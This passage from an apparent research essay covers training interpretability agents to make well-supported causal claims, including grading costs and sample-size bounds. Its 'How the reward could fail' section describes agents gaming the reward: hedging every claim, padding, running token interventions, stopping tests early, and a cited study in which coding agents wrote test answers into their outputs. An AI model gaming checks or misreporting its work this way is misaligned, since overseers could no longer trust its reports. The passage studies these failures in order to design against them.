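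A rule for causal wording could require a logged intervention on the same component, with the same measure of behaviour and a control, before an agent may write "causes", "drives" or "controls". The rule would take few resources to apply, and developers could inspect it. Medical journals have tried something similar with human authors. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, JAMA allows causal language only for randomised trials, and NEJM does not allow it for observational studies. But 59 of the 66 articles in that review used the term "risk factor", and some discussed risk factors as targets for intervention. An agent could similarly get round a list of restricted verbs by writing "the refusal feature", which suggests a causal role without using a verb.

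If the rule only deletes causal sentences, the agent can also satisfy it by never running an experiment. A more useful version would return each sentence with the name of the missing test, and let the agent either run the test or weaken the claim. An untrained agent with this version of the rule is the baseline that a trained agent has to beat.

A fair comparison would have four groups: an untrained agent and a trained one, each with and without the rule. All four would get the same matched pairs and the same budget for experiments. The researchers would count false causal claims, true causes the report left out, and experiments run. They should also ask readers what they expect to happen if someone removes the component, because changing the verb may not change what a reader concludes. The rule would probably prevent most blatant errors, such as reporting an ablation that never happened.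 Training would help more with choosing which experiment to run and recognising when a control undermines the result.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained an interpretability agent on this whole objective, which would combine grades for each claim, a penalty for running experiments, and tests on matched evidence. Existing work covers separate parts of it.

### How the reward could fail

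An agent can avoid false claims by claiming very little. If a developer tracks only the rate of false causal claims, an agent that always answers "is correlated with" would get a perfect score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *From Refuse to Richness*, where they trained models to write long factual answers. Strict penalties for unsupported claims improved accuracy but reduced coverage. Rewarding the model for covering a list of key points restored coverage but weakened the support for its claims. For an interpretability agent, coverage could mean the share of real effects it reports, out of those it could have established with its tools.

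The opposite strategy is to make many claims and hope that enough are right. *Think Through Uncertainty* addresses this by charging a fixed cost ε for each claim:

reward = sum of (1 if the claim is correct, otherwise 0) − ε × number of claims

A claim then increases the expected reward only if its chance of being right is greater than ε. The deduction limits padding, but a causal claim would still need a larger penalty for being wrong.

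If the reward requires an intervention, an agent may run a token one, such as ablating the feature on a single prompt or running a control and ignoring the result. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* describes a similar problem with proof checkers. An AI that has to satisfy the checker keeps revising its formal version of an argument until it passes, and may end up proving something different from what the author claimed.

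One defence is to make the agent declare its test in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, requires researchers to state the inputs, the interventions and the score whose average they want to estimate. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound shows how many runs a result needs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and 1 − δ is the confidence level. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 runs if the agent fixes the number beforehand. An agent that checks as it goes and stops when the result looks good needs a wider interval, about 11 points after 738 runs in the simplest version. Asiaee also gives a method that adapts to the variability of the results and needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in the paper's experiments. A test on only a few prompts would have such a wide interval that it could support almost no claim.

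Agents can also learn to exploit flaws in the grader. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design statistical models that were meant to predict well and be understandable to a language model from a printed description. To measure understanding, they used 43 tests in which the language model answered questions from the description. The instructions prohibited writing the answers into the description. Some of the resulting models scored well on these tests but much worse on 157 hidden ones, and the researchers found descriptions that recited the answers. Most of the models did generalise to the hidden tests. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.65 after the researchers excluded models with suspiciously large drops, though this exclusion would itself raise the correlation.

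Singh and colleagues suggest letting agents access the tests only through an interface that hides the questions and expected answers. An interpretability agent's grader could similarly hide its interventions and use features the agent has not studied. Comparing two reports on the same target and including targets with nothing to find, as Rosu and Wang did for auditors, would also help, as long as the judge still grades each claim.

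Joshi and colleagues paid about $88 to grade 186 claims with Claude Opus 4.5 and about $1 with Gemini 3 Flash, at February 2026 prices. At those rates, grading ten claims in each of 10,000 training reports would cost roughly $47,000 with Opus or $540 with Flash. Flash is affordable, but the models' grades for wording differed so often that a developer would need to check Flash's grades against human grades first. Interventions would also require many runs of the target model. If each of those 100,000 claims needed 738 runs and as many control runs, the total would be almost 150 million. Developers can reduce this number by measuring each feature's effect once and reusing the result as an answer key. They would then have to keep replacing the features, because an agent that sees the same ones often enough could memorize their effects and stop running experiments.
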